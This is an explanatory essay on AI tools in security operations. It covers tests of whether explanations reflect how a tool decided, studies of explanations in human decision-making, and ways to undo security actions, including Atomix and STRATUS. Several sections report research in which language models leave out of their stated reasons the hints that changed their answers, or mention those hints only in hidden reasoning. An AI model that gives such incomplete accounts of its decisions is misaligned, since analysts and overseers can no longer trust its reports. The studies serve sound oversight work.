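Only the rows differ, although the explanation implies that the columns should. The SOC will get a false alarm for every harmless laptop that still needs an update, and excluding the external address won't stop these alarms. Once IT installs the new version, the false alarms will stop, but the tool will also stop warning about malware that contacts its server every minute.

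People can't tell whether an explanation reflects how the tool decided by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who rate an explanation measure only its plausibility, because they would not need the explanation if they already knew how the model worked. Nor does an explanation have to reflect how the tool decided to help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better by trusting answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers.

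A test of faithfulness therefore has to examine the tool. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to fail in some cases, because it simplifies a complicated process. They therefore recommend measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

### Three kinds of explanation and a test for each

| Kind | For the laptop | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A ranked list of inputs, with connection timing at the top | Remove the top inputs and measure how far the tool's score changes. |
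| Counterfactual | "If the connections were irregular, the verdict would be harmless." | Make the connections irregular and see whether the verdict flips. |
| Written reasons | A paragraph about the suspicious traffic | Insert or remove a cue, such as the old version number. If the verdict changes, see whether the reasons mention the cue. |

All of these tests require running the tool again on an altered alert. A SOC whose vendor supplies only finished verdicts can't do them.

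#### Feature attributions

Suppose the tool gives the laptop a 90% probability of attack. If removing the connection times lowers this to 88%, and removing the software version lowers it to 15%, an attribution that puts the times first is unfaithful. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, call their version of this test descriptive accuracy. For an input *x*, a tool *f* and its original verdict *c*,

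DA_k = the score that *f* gives to *c* after removal of the *k* top-ranked features from *x*.

The faster this score falls as *k* increases, the better the attribution has identified what the tool relied on.

The test can reject a good attribution when two features carry the same information. If an old version number and an old installation date would each be enough to trigger the verdict, removing only one does not change it. Keeping only the top-ranked features and checking whether the verdict stays the same would help detect this. Removal can also create an alert unlike any real one, such as a laptop with no software version, and the tool may respond to it unpredictably.

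Warnecke and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four neural networks. Two of the networks detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files, and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code. The methods often disagreed, and on the source-code network each produced a different list of the ten most important features.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA estimate each feature's importance by making random changes to the input, so their results can vary between runs. When the researchers reran them on the same inputs, fewer than half of the top features matched on average. Integrated gradients, which uses the network's internal calculations, gave the same list every time and had the best average result on the removal test. But a repeatable list can still be wrong. A simpler gradient-based method was just as repeatable, yet removing its top features had little effect on the output of one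 of the Android networks.

Verdicts of "harmless" were especially hard to explain. The random-change methods work only if some of their changes flip the verdict, but deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. The researchers found that flips in 5% of the changes could be enough, but on the other Android network only 31% of harmless apps reached that share. For the rest, an analyst might get an empty explanation, which makes it even harder to check a verdict that nothing is wrong. (Warnecke and colleagues use "completeness" for a method's ability to explain every input, which is different from the meaning in the table above.)

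The attributions also exposed real cases similar to the laptop's software version. The PDF detector gave weight to the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document. One Android detector classified an app as harmless partly because it used a touchscreen, appeared in the phone's app launcher and had permission to use the internet, although malware often has the same features. Analysts would find these explanations silly and would probably rate them poorly in a survey, but the explanations were valuable because they showed the developers what was wrong with the detectors. A vendor that chooses explanations by how much analysts like them could remove the ones that reveal such problems.

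These networks are much older than today's language models, and a tool that reads whole log entries has no short list of features to remove. The SOC can still apply the same idea by deleting a field or a search result and running the tool again. Attackers could also manipulate the explanation. Warnecke and colleagues report that researchers have shown a manipulated input can produce a chosen explanation without changing the verdict, but they say this is harder with malware than with images because the program still has to work.

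#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different verdict. The claim that the tool would have called the laptop "harmless" if its connections had been irregular is easy to test. The SOC copies the alert, makes the connection times irregular and runs the tool again. The tool still flags the laptop, so the claim is false. If the SOC changes the version number instead, the verdict changes to "harmless".

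An explanation can pass this test without showing why the tool reached its verdict. Adding the laptop to the tool's ignore list would also flip the verdict, but the laptop's absence from that list does not explain why the tool found it suspicious. A good counterfactual makes a small change to something relevant. The change also has to be realistic. Installing a new version would alter file names and dates as well as the version number, so changing the version number alone would not be realistic.

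Language models can give different verdicts on identical input, so if the verdict changes once after an alert is altered, that might be chance. If the tool flags the original alert in ten out of ten runs and the altered one in two out of ten, the change almost certainly mattered. If it flags the altered one in eight out of ten, the change may not have mattered. A language model can also write a counterfactual without having tested it. Unless the software has made the change and recorded the result, the counterfactual needs the same skepticism as any other reason the model writes.

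#### Written reasons

For written reasons, the experimenter plants a cue and looks for it in the model's account. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the test to multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong option. One hint attributes that option to a Stanford professor.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced the model.
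4. In those cases only, a second model judges whether the first one's reasoning acknowledged its dependence on the hint.

A SOC could do the same by running 100 past alerts twice, once with a current software version and once with an old one. If the verdict changes in 20 cases and the tool's stated reasons mention the version in 5 of them, the acknowledgment rate for that cue is 25%. The SOC would also need to run some unchanged alerts twice to measure how often the verdict changes by itself.

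Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A model that leaves out the cue has given an incomplete account of its verdict, but a model that mentions the cue may still have left out something else that affected the verdict.

### How often language models mention what changed their answer

The best-known results come from tests that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. The tests used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

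Young's own tests, from March 2026, covered 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was 69.7% over all 10,276 cases of influence. Larger models did not have clearly higher rates. The tests did not include the leading commercial models of late 2026, so a SOC that uses one would need to test it.

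These higher rates don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a different standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint may explain the gap.

The standard makes a large difference. When Young used a method that first looked for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the judge did not think the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Similarly, if a SOC report mentioned a senior analyst's note along with five other facts, the reader couldn't tell whether the note settled the verdict.

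Chance probably makes the models look somewhat less faithful than they are. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and an unsure model might have switched to the hinted option anyway. One hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and models switched to that option in 186 of 5,976 runs (about 3%). If chance caused the same number of switches for each of the other five hints, excluding those switches would raise the overall acknowledgment rate from 70% to about 77%. The rate for the least acknowledged hint would rise from 36% to about 50%.

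That hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. In a SOC, the equivalent would be a ticket showing that the tool had already cleared a similar alert. The tool could repeat its earlier verdict with new reasons, and an analyst might then think the two verdicts were independent.

Results from misleading hints may also not apply to the cues that matter most in everyday use. Young cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A shortcut that a security tool has learned, such as relying on an old software version, is usually helpful, because otherwise the tool would not have learned it. If the pattern holds for other models, their written reasons may leave out these shortcuts.

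#### What the analyst gets to read

Many tools show analysts the model's final answer but not its chain of reasoning. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted option and searched both the chain of reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
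| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An analyst who read only the answers would have missed any mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases. The share of cases in which the mention appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, but there may be a simpler explanation. The search words included common ones such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which could appear by accident, especially in a long chain of reasoning. The prompt also told the models to select exactly one option, which left little room for reasons in the answer. A security tool that asks the model for a full report might therefore get more acknowledgments in the answer than these tests did.

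Analysts would need a lot of time to read the whole chain. In Young's tests, the typical length ranged from about 830 to 3,800 tokens, depending on the model. A 3,800-token chain would take roughly 12 minutes to read, and a chain about a security investigation could be much longer. Software could instead search the chain for facts missing from the report, such as the laptop's software version, and list them for the analyst.

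### An experiment with four displays

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) studied only whether explanations help analysts, which is a separate question from whether they reflect how the tool decided. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify 16 simulated alerts each, four with each type of display. The combined display showed a confidence bar, and participants could open written reasons underneath it.

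| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | "Trust calibration" (0–100) | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactuals | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Accuracy was higher with the combined display, but its advantage is uncertain because each accuracy figure is based on only 96 decisions. If those decisions are treated as independent, the 17-point advantage over the confidence display has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 29 points, and the interval for the 11-point advantage over written reasons includes zero. Rajhans reports much stronger statistical evidence, with an F statistic of 18.4 for the differences in accuracy, but a value of about 3 would be more typical with only four decisions per person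 and display. Rajhans also warns that the sample is small and that the results need confirmation in working SOCs.

"Trust calibration" is a misleading name for the fourth measure. The score comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, so a participant who completely trusted a bad recommendation would score high. Measuring calibrated trust would require comparing how often participants accepted right and wrong recommendations. Rajhans also calls the changed decisions under the combined display "justified", but the study counted every change made after reading an explanation, whether or not it corrected a mistake.

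A language model wrote the reasons to a fixed pattern of observation, reasoning and conclusion, and the study did not test whether they named what had produced the recommendations. Some counterfactuals came with sliders that let participants change a fact and see how the decision changed. If the sliders reran the recommendation rule, participants could test the explanation themselves, which might be why one participant called counterfactuals the clearest way to check the AI's logic. Counterfactuals also had the highest workload.

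The study had no group without explanations or confidence figures, and Rajhans does not report how often the recommendations were right. The better displays might have helped participants catch errors, or persuaded them to accept recommendations that were mostly correct. The use of students makes the results even harder to apply to a SOC, because novices tended to accept written reasons uncritically, while several practitioners hesitated to trust them.

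### When explanations reduce over-trust

The usual argument for explanations is that analysts who can see a tool's reasons will catch more of its mistakes. This depends on four premises:

1. When the tool is wrong, its explanation contains a visible sign of the mistake.
2. Looking for the sign takes little enough effort that analysts will do it.
3. Analysts who find the sign will reject the verdict.
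4. The explanation doesn't persuade analysts to accept about as many other mistakes that they would have caught without it.

Often there is no visible sign that an alert is wrong. Even if the laptop is harmless, the explanation describes its traffic accurately, so checking it against the log reveals no error. The planted errors in the Microsoft trial also came with plausible reasons. If the tool had relied on the software version, a faithful explanation would help because it would show the analyst how weak the case was. But if the tool had relied on the regular connections and they came from an update program, a faithful explanation would still look convincing.

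The best evidence on effort comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five experiments, 731 online participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four options, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route to the exit highlighted on the maze.

The highlighted route reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the effort involved. Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking a route through it, but solving a large maze is much harder than checking a route through it. When the researchers gave the route as a list of words ("left, up, right, up"), it was so tedious to follow that people did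 no better than without an explanation.

People also checked more when they had more to gain. In the largest mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

Another version turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Each of the 15 people who saw it was shown three wrong exits, and none accepted any of them. With 45 chances and no mistakes, the true rate of accepting a wrong exit is probably below about 7%. This supports the premise that people reject a verdict once they can clearly see it is wrong.

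However, whenever the simulated AI in the experiments was wrong, its route went through a wall, so there was always a visible sign of the error. The explanations reduced over-trust even though there was no real decision process for them to reflect.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested what explanations add to a confidence figure. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers. For reviews, either the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it most or an expert highlighted a convincing phrase. For the logic questions, the researchers supplied short written arguments.

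The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights reached 88%. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which contradicts the last premise.

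A small calculation shows how these effects can cancel out. Let *q* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *x* the increase in how often people accept right answers and *y* the increase in how often they accept wrong ones. In a task with two options,

change in accuracy = *qx* − (1 − *q*)*y*.

If the AI is right 84% of the time, an explanation that raises acceptance of right answers by 2 percentage points and of wrong answers by 10.5 leaves overall accuracy unchanged. A SOC could still be worse off, since accepting a wrong "harmless" verdict may do far more damage than rejecting a right one.

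Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, workers who saw highlights for its chosen answer were about 5 points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. Workers found out after every answer whether they had been right, which helped them learn, but analysts rarely get such quick feedback.

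The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People became more suspicious of the uncertain answers and agreed with them less often, but they did not necessarily know the right answer, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

The two sets of experiments are consistent. Reading a beer review takes seconds, so highlighting a few words hardly makes the answer easier to check. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, so even wrong answers came with arguments designed to sound reasonable. A fluent paragraph from a language model is more like those arguments than like a route that visibly crosses a wall.

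*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes this into a theory that explanations help people make decisions only if they make the answer easier to verify. Under this theory, whether the explanation is faithful is "largely irrelevant." The paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld classified the comparisons after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgment.

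The theory also has a gap that matters in security. A valid route proves that a maze has an exit, but Fok and Weld point out that an invalid route doesn't prove that it has none. Explanations probably help analysts less with "harmless" verdicts, which are likewise harder to verify than "malicious" ones.

Fok and Weld limit the argument to individual decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict how it will handle new cases. This suggests giving different explanations to different people. An analyst with one alert to close needs evidence that is quick to check. The engineer who maintains the tool needs to know about the software version, because it will affect the tool's verdicts on many other laptops.

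### What to show when nobody has tested the reasons

Most SOCs will not know how faithful their tool's written reasons are. The tool can still show which searches it ran and which records they returned, provided that the surrounding software keeps this list and the language model can't edit it. For the laptop, the list might look like this:

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Firewall log for the laptop, 09:00–10:00 | 60 connections to one external address |
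| Firewall log for all machines, last 30 days | No other machine contacted the address |
| Software installed on the laptop | Remote-access program, two versions out of date |
| Two reputation services | No reports about the address |

The model's account of the traffic would go under a separate heading, such as "Reasons written by the AI, not tested". An analyst could then notice that the tool had retrieved the software version but not mentioned it. Screenshots of the results, like those in the university study, would let the analyst confirm the records quickly, but they couldn't show which record had produced the verdict.

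A list of what the model received narrows down what could have influenced its verdict, because a log it never received can't have done so. For this to work, the list has to include everything besides the logs, such as the alert text, notes from earlier tickets and an analyst's saved instructions. Otherwise, a standing instruction to treat some machines as harmless could determine the verdict without appearing on the screen.

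If the SOC also keeps a copy of this material, it can test a doubtful verdict later by removing one item at a time and rerunning the tool. The four searches above would need four extra runs, plus a few repeats to allow for chance. Testing all 293 alerts in the earlier example this way would take at least 1,172 runs, which may be too expensive. A SOC could reserve the test for proposals to isolate systems as important as a domain controller, where acting on a verdict that depends only on an old version number could lock out thousands of people.

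## Which security actions can be undone

If the tool isolates the laptop because of its old software version and an analyst later discovers the mistake, the analyst can release it with one click, but the salesperson has still lost a morning's work. If the tool had wiped the laptop, the analyst could not click to restore the files. Most responses fall between these two cases, because an "undo" button can reverse one effect of an action and leave others in place.

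### Restoring, compensating and expiring

To undo an action is to return a system to its state before that action. If *s* is the earlier state and *a*(*s*) is the state that the action produces, an exact undo *u* satisfies

*u*(*a*(*s*)) = *s*.

Restoring a saved copy of the earlier state works well if nothing else has changed since. Suppose a tool mistakenly adds an address to a firewall's block list, which had 40 entries, and an analyst then adds a different address. Restoring the saved list of 40 removes both new entries. Deleting only the tool's entry leaves 41, the same list as if the tool had done nothing.

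Deleting that entry is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) explains the difference with airline bookings. To cancel a seat, a program should subtract one from the number of reservations. Restoring the old number would erase any bookings other customers had made in the meantime. Compensation may also be the only option when an effect has left the system. If the SOC wrongly deletes an invitation, it can return the message and apologize, but the employee has still missed the meeting.

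An action can also expire. If a tool blocks an address until 18:00, the block ends then, even if nobody has noticed that it was a mistake or the address belongs to an attacker.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server that could restore an old state without losing later work, including newly arrived mail. The system saved regular snapshots and recorded every user request. After a mistake, the operator restored a snapshot, fixed the problem and reran the recorded requests, and so did not need a separate undo procedure for every possible mistake.

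### Five conditions for a working undo

1. **Somebody recorded the earlier state.** If a tool disables an account that was already disabled, as the university's AI agent once proposed, and later "undoes" this by enabling the account, it opens an account that a colleague closed on purpose.
2. **An inverse exists.** Releasing a laptop reverses its isolation, but nothing reverses a wipe.
3. **Later changes do not conflict.** An internal address that belonged to the suspicious laptop yesterday may belong to a printer today.
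4. **Somebody can still run it.** The person needs the right permissions, and the order has to reach the machine.
5. **It comes in time.** Enabling an account after an hour may cost the employee very little, but doing so after a deadline has passed may cost a contract.

Designers can allow more time to undo an action, as Brown and Patterson did with their email server. When a misconfigured server rejects a valid email, the sender gets a failure notice and may make other arrangements, so delivering the message later could cause confusion. The prototype immediately told the sender that delivery had failed but that it would keep trying, and typically held back the final notice for four hours. An operator who fixed the configuration within that time could still deliver the message.

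An action can also cut off the access needed to undo it. Isolating a laptop is supposed to leave its connection to the security service open, so that the service can later send the order to release it. But Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that a laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN (an encrypted tunnel to the company's network) can't reach Microsoft Defender's cloud service once it is isolated. A laptop behind a web proxy may not recover either. For some versions of Windows, an administrator can download a release script that works only on the isolated device and expires after three days.

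The security company Red Canary's support page *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* tells administrators to transfer the script to the computer and run it there. An employee who works from home may have to bring the laptop to an office. The page also suggests restarting the computer first, which may fix the connection but erases any evidence in its memory. A SOC can find these problems in advance by isolating and releasing a test machine on each kind of network it uses.

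### What an undo leaves behind

The table assumes that the conditions above hold.

| Action | Inverse | What remains afterwards | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Release it | Lost working time. An attacker may have noticed the lost connection. | None for the release itself, though automatic isolation may expire first |
| Block an address | Remove the block | Missed connections. An attacker may have switched to another address. | None, but the address may change owner |
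| Disable an account | Enable it | Interrupted work and failed scheduled jobs. An attacker may have seen a login fail. | Until somebody deletes the account |
| Quarantine a file | Put it back | Programs that needed the file may have failed. | Until the tool empties its quarantine |
| Delete an email | Recover it from the mail server | The recipient may have missed a deadline. | Until the server purges deleted mail |
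| Wipe a machine | None, though a backup can restore some files | Work since the last backup and evidence on the disk are lost. | The backup has to exist before the wipe |
| Close an alert | Reopen it | An attacker has had more time. | Until the SOC deletes the logs |

If a security action alerts an attacker, no action in the "inverse" column can undo that. For example, if the SOC isolates a laptop and releases it an hour later, an attacker who was using it may spend that hour deleting traces on other machines.

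Products also differ in where they offer an undo. Microsoft lists nine kinds of action that analysts can reverse from Defender's history page, including isolating a device and quarantining a file. The list doesn't include deleting an email. Defender "soft deletes" emails, which leaves them recoverable for a time, but analysts have to restore them by another route.

A milder action can cause less permanent loss. When Defender "contains" a suspicious user, it normally ends the person's remote sessions and every program running in them, and releasing the user later won't bring back an unsaved document. Microsoft describes a newer variant that blocks new sessions without ending existing ones, for users Defender predicts are at high risk. This protects the document, but it also lets an attacker who has already logged in keep using that session.

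Undoing an action can itself have side effects. For example, containing a user on a domain controller changes a policy, and the change spreads to the organization's other domain controllers. Undoing the containment reverses the change and starts a second round of updates. A SOC that monitors such policies may get an alert from each round.

#### When expiry helps the attacker

In Defender, manual device isolation doesn't expire. According to the vendor Attic Security, somebody has to release the device, and if it is offline, the release waits until it reconnects. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that automatic isolation ends after a defined period unless an analyst ends it sooner. When Defender's automatic attack disruption contains a user, the containment ends within five days.

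Letting isolation expire limits the damage when a healthy computer is isolated by mistake and nobody notices. But it also reconnects any compromised computer that nobody has cleaned in time. If Microsoft's 99% figure for automatic containment holds, 99 of every 100 isolated computers are compromised.

Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first detection in an attack on the company QNET. By then the malware had begun preparing to survive a restart, so reconnecting the computer without cleaning it could have let the attack continue. A tool could reduce this risk by warning an analyst before the isolation expires and extending it while an investigation is open. Automatic expiry is easier to justify for a less accurate tool, like the one in the earlier example with 95 real alerts and 198 false ones.

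### Closing an alert is also an action

Closing an alert affects what people do next, though it can seem safe, or like no action at all, because it changes nothing on the laptop. An unread alert is still in the queue, where somebody may investigate it. Once the tool or an analyst closes it, nobody is likely to look again, and the logs that could prove the decision wrong get closer to deletion.

A mistaken closure is also harder to notice than a mistaken isolation. The user of a healthy laptop that the SOC has isolated will probably call within the hour, but an attacker whose alert has been closed has good reason to stay quiet. A "reopen" button is therefore of little use unless something prompts a person to press it.

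Suppose an analyst closes the laptop alert on March 1 because two reputation services have no reports about the external address, and the SOC keeps its logs for 90 days. On March 20, one of the services lists the address as malicious. If the SOC automatically compares new reports with closed alerts, it can reopen the alert and search the logs for what the attacker did. If the report arrives on June 10 instead, the SOC can still reopen the alert, but it will have deleted the logs from March 1.

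For this to work, the ticket has to record why the analyst closed the alert, in a form that software can search. "No reports about this address" works better than "looks fine". The SOC can also copy the 60 log entries about the laptop into the ticket, which takes far less storage than keeping every log for another year. The copy would preserve the evidence behind the original decision, but it wouldn't show what the attacker did afterwards.

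Reopening the alert on March 20 still leaves the attacker with a 19-day head start. Reopening an alert therefore reverses the closure in the ticket system, but it may not reverse the closure's effect on the attack.

### Transactions, sagas and delayed commitment

Responses often involve several actions, and a failure partway through can leave a mess. Databases deal with this problem by grouping changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all:

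1. Before each change, the database records the old value.
2. It makes the changes while keeping other users away from the affected data.
3. If every change succeeds, it commits, which makes the changes permanent.
4. If one fails, it aborts and puts the old values back.

A SOC can't undo a whole containment as a single action, because the laptop, the firewall and the login system keep separate records. An attacker may also notice the isolation as soon as it begins, and lifting the isolation doesn't reverse that.

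Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga for long tasks that can't keep everyone else waiting. A saga is a series of smaller transactions, each of which takes effect immediately and has its own compensating action. With *T* for a step and *C* for its compensation, the system guarantees that it will run either

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Suppose a tool creates a temporary administrator account and then uses it to block an address. If the tool deletes the account first when undoing these steps, it may no longer have permission to remove the block.

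A saga can also recover by completing the missing steps instead of reversing the finished ones. Both methods need instructions that remain available after the failure. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing each step's compensation code in the database before the step becomes permanent. Similarly, a SOC could not use a release procedure stored only on a computer that had crashed.

Sagas don't help with a step that has no compensating action, such as a wipe. A system can instead hold such a step back until everything it depends on has succeeded.

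#### A containment that fails at the second step

Suppose a tool responds to the laptop alert with three steps. It saves the compensations before it starts and marks the wipe as irreversible.

| Step | Compensation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the laptop | Release it | Done |
| 2. Disable the employee's account | Enable it, if it was enabled before | No reply |
| 3. Wipe the laptop | None | Held back |

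When a request to disable an account gets no reply, the login system may have rejected it, or it may have disabled the account and then lost the connection before confirming. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this kind of situation in 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription. The agents completed 84% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

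Agents that simply repeated the request caused duplicate effects, such as charging a customer twice, in 53% of trials. That figure depends heavily on the choice of workflows, because five of the 12 produced a duplicate every time. The main test used two small models, but larger commercial models showed the same gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

Disabling an account twice has the same effect as disabling it once, so the tool could safely repeat that request. But if the step were "reset the password and text the new one to the employee", repeating it could invalidate the password in the first text. Checking the account's current state first is safer in both cases.

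Suppose the check shows that the account is still active and the tool lacks permission to disable it. A saga that recovers backward would then release the laptop. If the attack is real, this would give the attacker both the laptop and the account. Isolating the laptop is useful even if the account stays active, and a permission error is no evidence that the laptop is healthy. Backward recovery makes sense for a holiday booking, where a hotel room is useless without the flight.

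It is better to leave the laptop isolated, ask somebody with permission to disable the account, and keep holding off on the wipe, because the disk may show whether the attacker used the account on other machines. If the investigation finds that the alert was false, an analyst releases the laptop, and the tool has no account to re-enable or files to replace. Whether to end the isolation should therefore depend on the investigation's verdict, not on whether the tool managed to disable the account.

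### Atomix: holding back what can't be reversed

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with delayed commitment in software that sits between an AI agent and its tools. Developers first classify each tool's effects. The software then handles a group of related actions as follows:

1. It runs reversible actions, such as booking a hotel, immediately. It holds irreversible ones, such as sending an email, and tells the agent that they are waiting.
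2. When the agent has finished, it closes the list so that nothing else can join the group.
3. It waits until no earlier, unfinished work can still affect the same resources.
4. If all is well, it commits and sends the email. Otherwise it discards the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order.

In one test, agents handled customer service tasks for an online shop while researchers gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. With Atomix, the agents completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. A simpler method that saves progress and replays it did about as well, with 16. The other methods, including sagas, managed 0% to 7%.

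Atomix had a clearer advantage over both the replay method and sagas in a test with emails that should never be sent because the surrounding task had failed. It sent none of the 500 emails, while the replay method sent 200 and sagas sent 400. These totals reflect the test's design more than any natural failure rate, because the test used five causes of failure with 100 trials each, and sagas sent the emails under four of them. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more custom code for each tool.

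When the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong class, Atomix let 300 of the 500 out. This is a serious problem for security tools because the right class can change over time. A deleted email can be recovered until the mail server purges it, and wiping a laptop does much less harm if a backup finished an hour ago. A tool would need to check such facts just before acting. Even with correct classes, a tool can't ensure that two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If it wipes one laptop and the command for the next one fails, it can't undo the first wipe.

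### STRATUS: undoing whatever makes things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use undo to let AI agents experiment with repairs to a failing cloud service. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair and a fourth can undo the attempt. They measure the severity of the failure as

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

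where the weights *w* are positive. Before each attempt, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has not increased, the changes stay. If it has, or if the system has crashed, STRATUS reverses the changes, starting with the latest.

The severity may rise during an attempt. In one example, it goes from 12 to 18 while a machine is out of service and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, a bad software version raises it from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the severity returns to 15. Undoing such changes guarantees that no completed attempt leaves the service worse than it was before, provided that every undo works exactly and only one agent makes changes at a time. To make sure it can undo its changes, STRATUS rejects or replaces actions it can't reverse. For example, it moves a file to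 a backup disk instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested three versions with the model GPT-4o on 13 simulated cloud failures.

| Version | Failures fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Try another repair without undoing the first | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Make only one attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Without undo, further attempts fixed only one more failure, probably because each attempt started from the damage left by the previous one. The sample is small, but nine against three is a large gap. On a second set of problems, STRATUS fixed 9 of 18. In eight of the problems it relied on restarting components, which worked because the artificial faults, unlike many real ones, did not persist after a restart.

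Neither STRATUS nor Atomix has been shown to work in security response. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on cloud failures, Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on tasks such as shop orders, and neither test included an attacker.

STRATUS's rule would need a different measure of severity in a SOC. With all the weights set to 1, a compromised laptop with one open alert has a severity of 1. If the tool correctly isolates the laptop, the alert stays open and one machine is out of service, so the severity rises to 2 and STRATUS would release the laptop. If the tool instead added an exclusion that hid the alert, the severity would fall to 0 and STRATUS would keep the change. A better measure would include how far the attacker has got, but the SOC is usually still trying to find that out.

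An attacker also breaks the assumption that only one party changes the system at a time. If malware was already on the laptop when the tool saved its state, restoring that state could bring the malware back.

### Google links that Defender classified as malicious

On September 2, 2026, Microsoft Defender began classifying Google Search links in emails and Teams messages as malicious and blocking people from opening them. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* reports that the incident lasted about seven and a half hours. Microsoft blamed inaccurate behavior in its threat-detection process and marked the problem resolved at 10:17 UTC, but warned that some users might still be affected while the correction spread.

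Most of the conditions for an undo were met. Microsoft knew how Defender should classify Google, could change the classification and still had access to its own service. But the error had also caused many false alerts and incidents in SOCs, according to WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026). That article appeared about six hours after the official resolution but still described the correction as under way. It may have relied on an earlier notice, or the correction may have been slow to spread. A SOC could open one of the blocked links to check whether the correction had reached it.

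Correcting a verdict doesn't automatically reverse the actions that followed from it. If a SOC's own tool disables the account of anyone who clicks a link Microsoft has classified as malicious, those accounts stay disabled when Microsoft corrects the classification. To find them, the SOC needs a record that connects each action to the verdict behind it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. Each task would have an identifier attached to its changes in every system, so that software could later find and reverse them without affecting another agent's work.

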